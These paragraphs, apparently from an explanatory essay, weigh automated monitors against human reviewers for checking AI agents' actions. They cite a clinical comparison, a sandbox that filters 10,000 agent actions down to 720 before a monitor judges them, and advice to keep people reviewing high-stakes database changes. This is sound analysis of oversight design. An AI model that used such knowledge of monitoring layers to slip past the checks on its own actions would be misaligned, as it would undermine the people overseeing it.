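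Human reviewers can perform poorly even when they are not hurried. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) compared an AI agent with six clinicians who judged readings sent in by patients at home. The agent recognised 97.5 per cent of the emergencies, while the clinicians, who had unlimited time, recognised 60 per cent. The comparison was not quite equal, because the agent could look up more of each patient's history than the clinicians' prepared summary gave them. Individual clinicians' scores ranged from 13 to 80 per cent, so human review is a very inconsistent standard for judging software.

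The reply is convincing for routine permission prompts, because keeping a human reviewer who approves nearly everything protects nobody. It is less convincing as an argument for cutting staff, since reviewers' fatigue is partly a result of how the company uses them. In OpenAI's sample, the sandbox reduced 10,000 actions to 720 before any model made a judgement, and a monitor could then reduce those to a few that a rested reviewer has time to read. A fair test would compare the monitor alone with the monitor and a rested reviewer together.

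Whether an automated monitor can replace a human reviewer also depends on the action. A developer may face hundreds of routine commands in a day, but a company changes the structure of its main customer database only occasionally and can give one expert an afternoon to check the change. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which a company can do only if it still employs someone who understands those systems.
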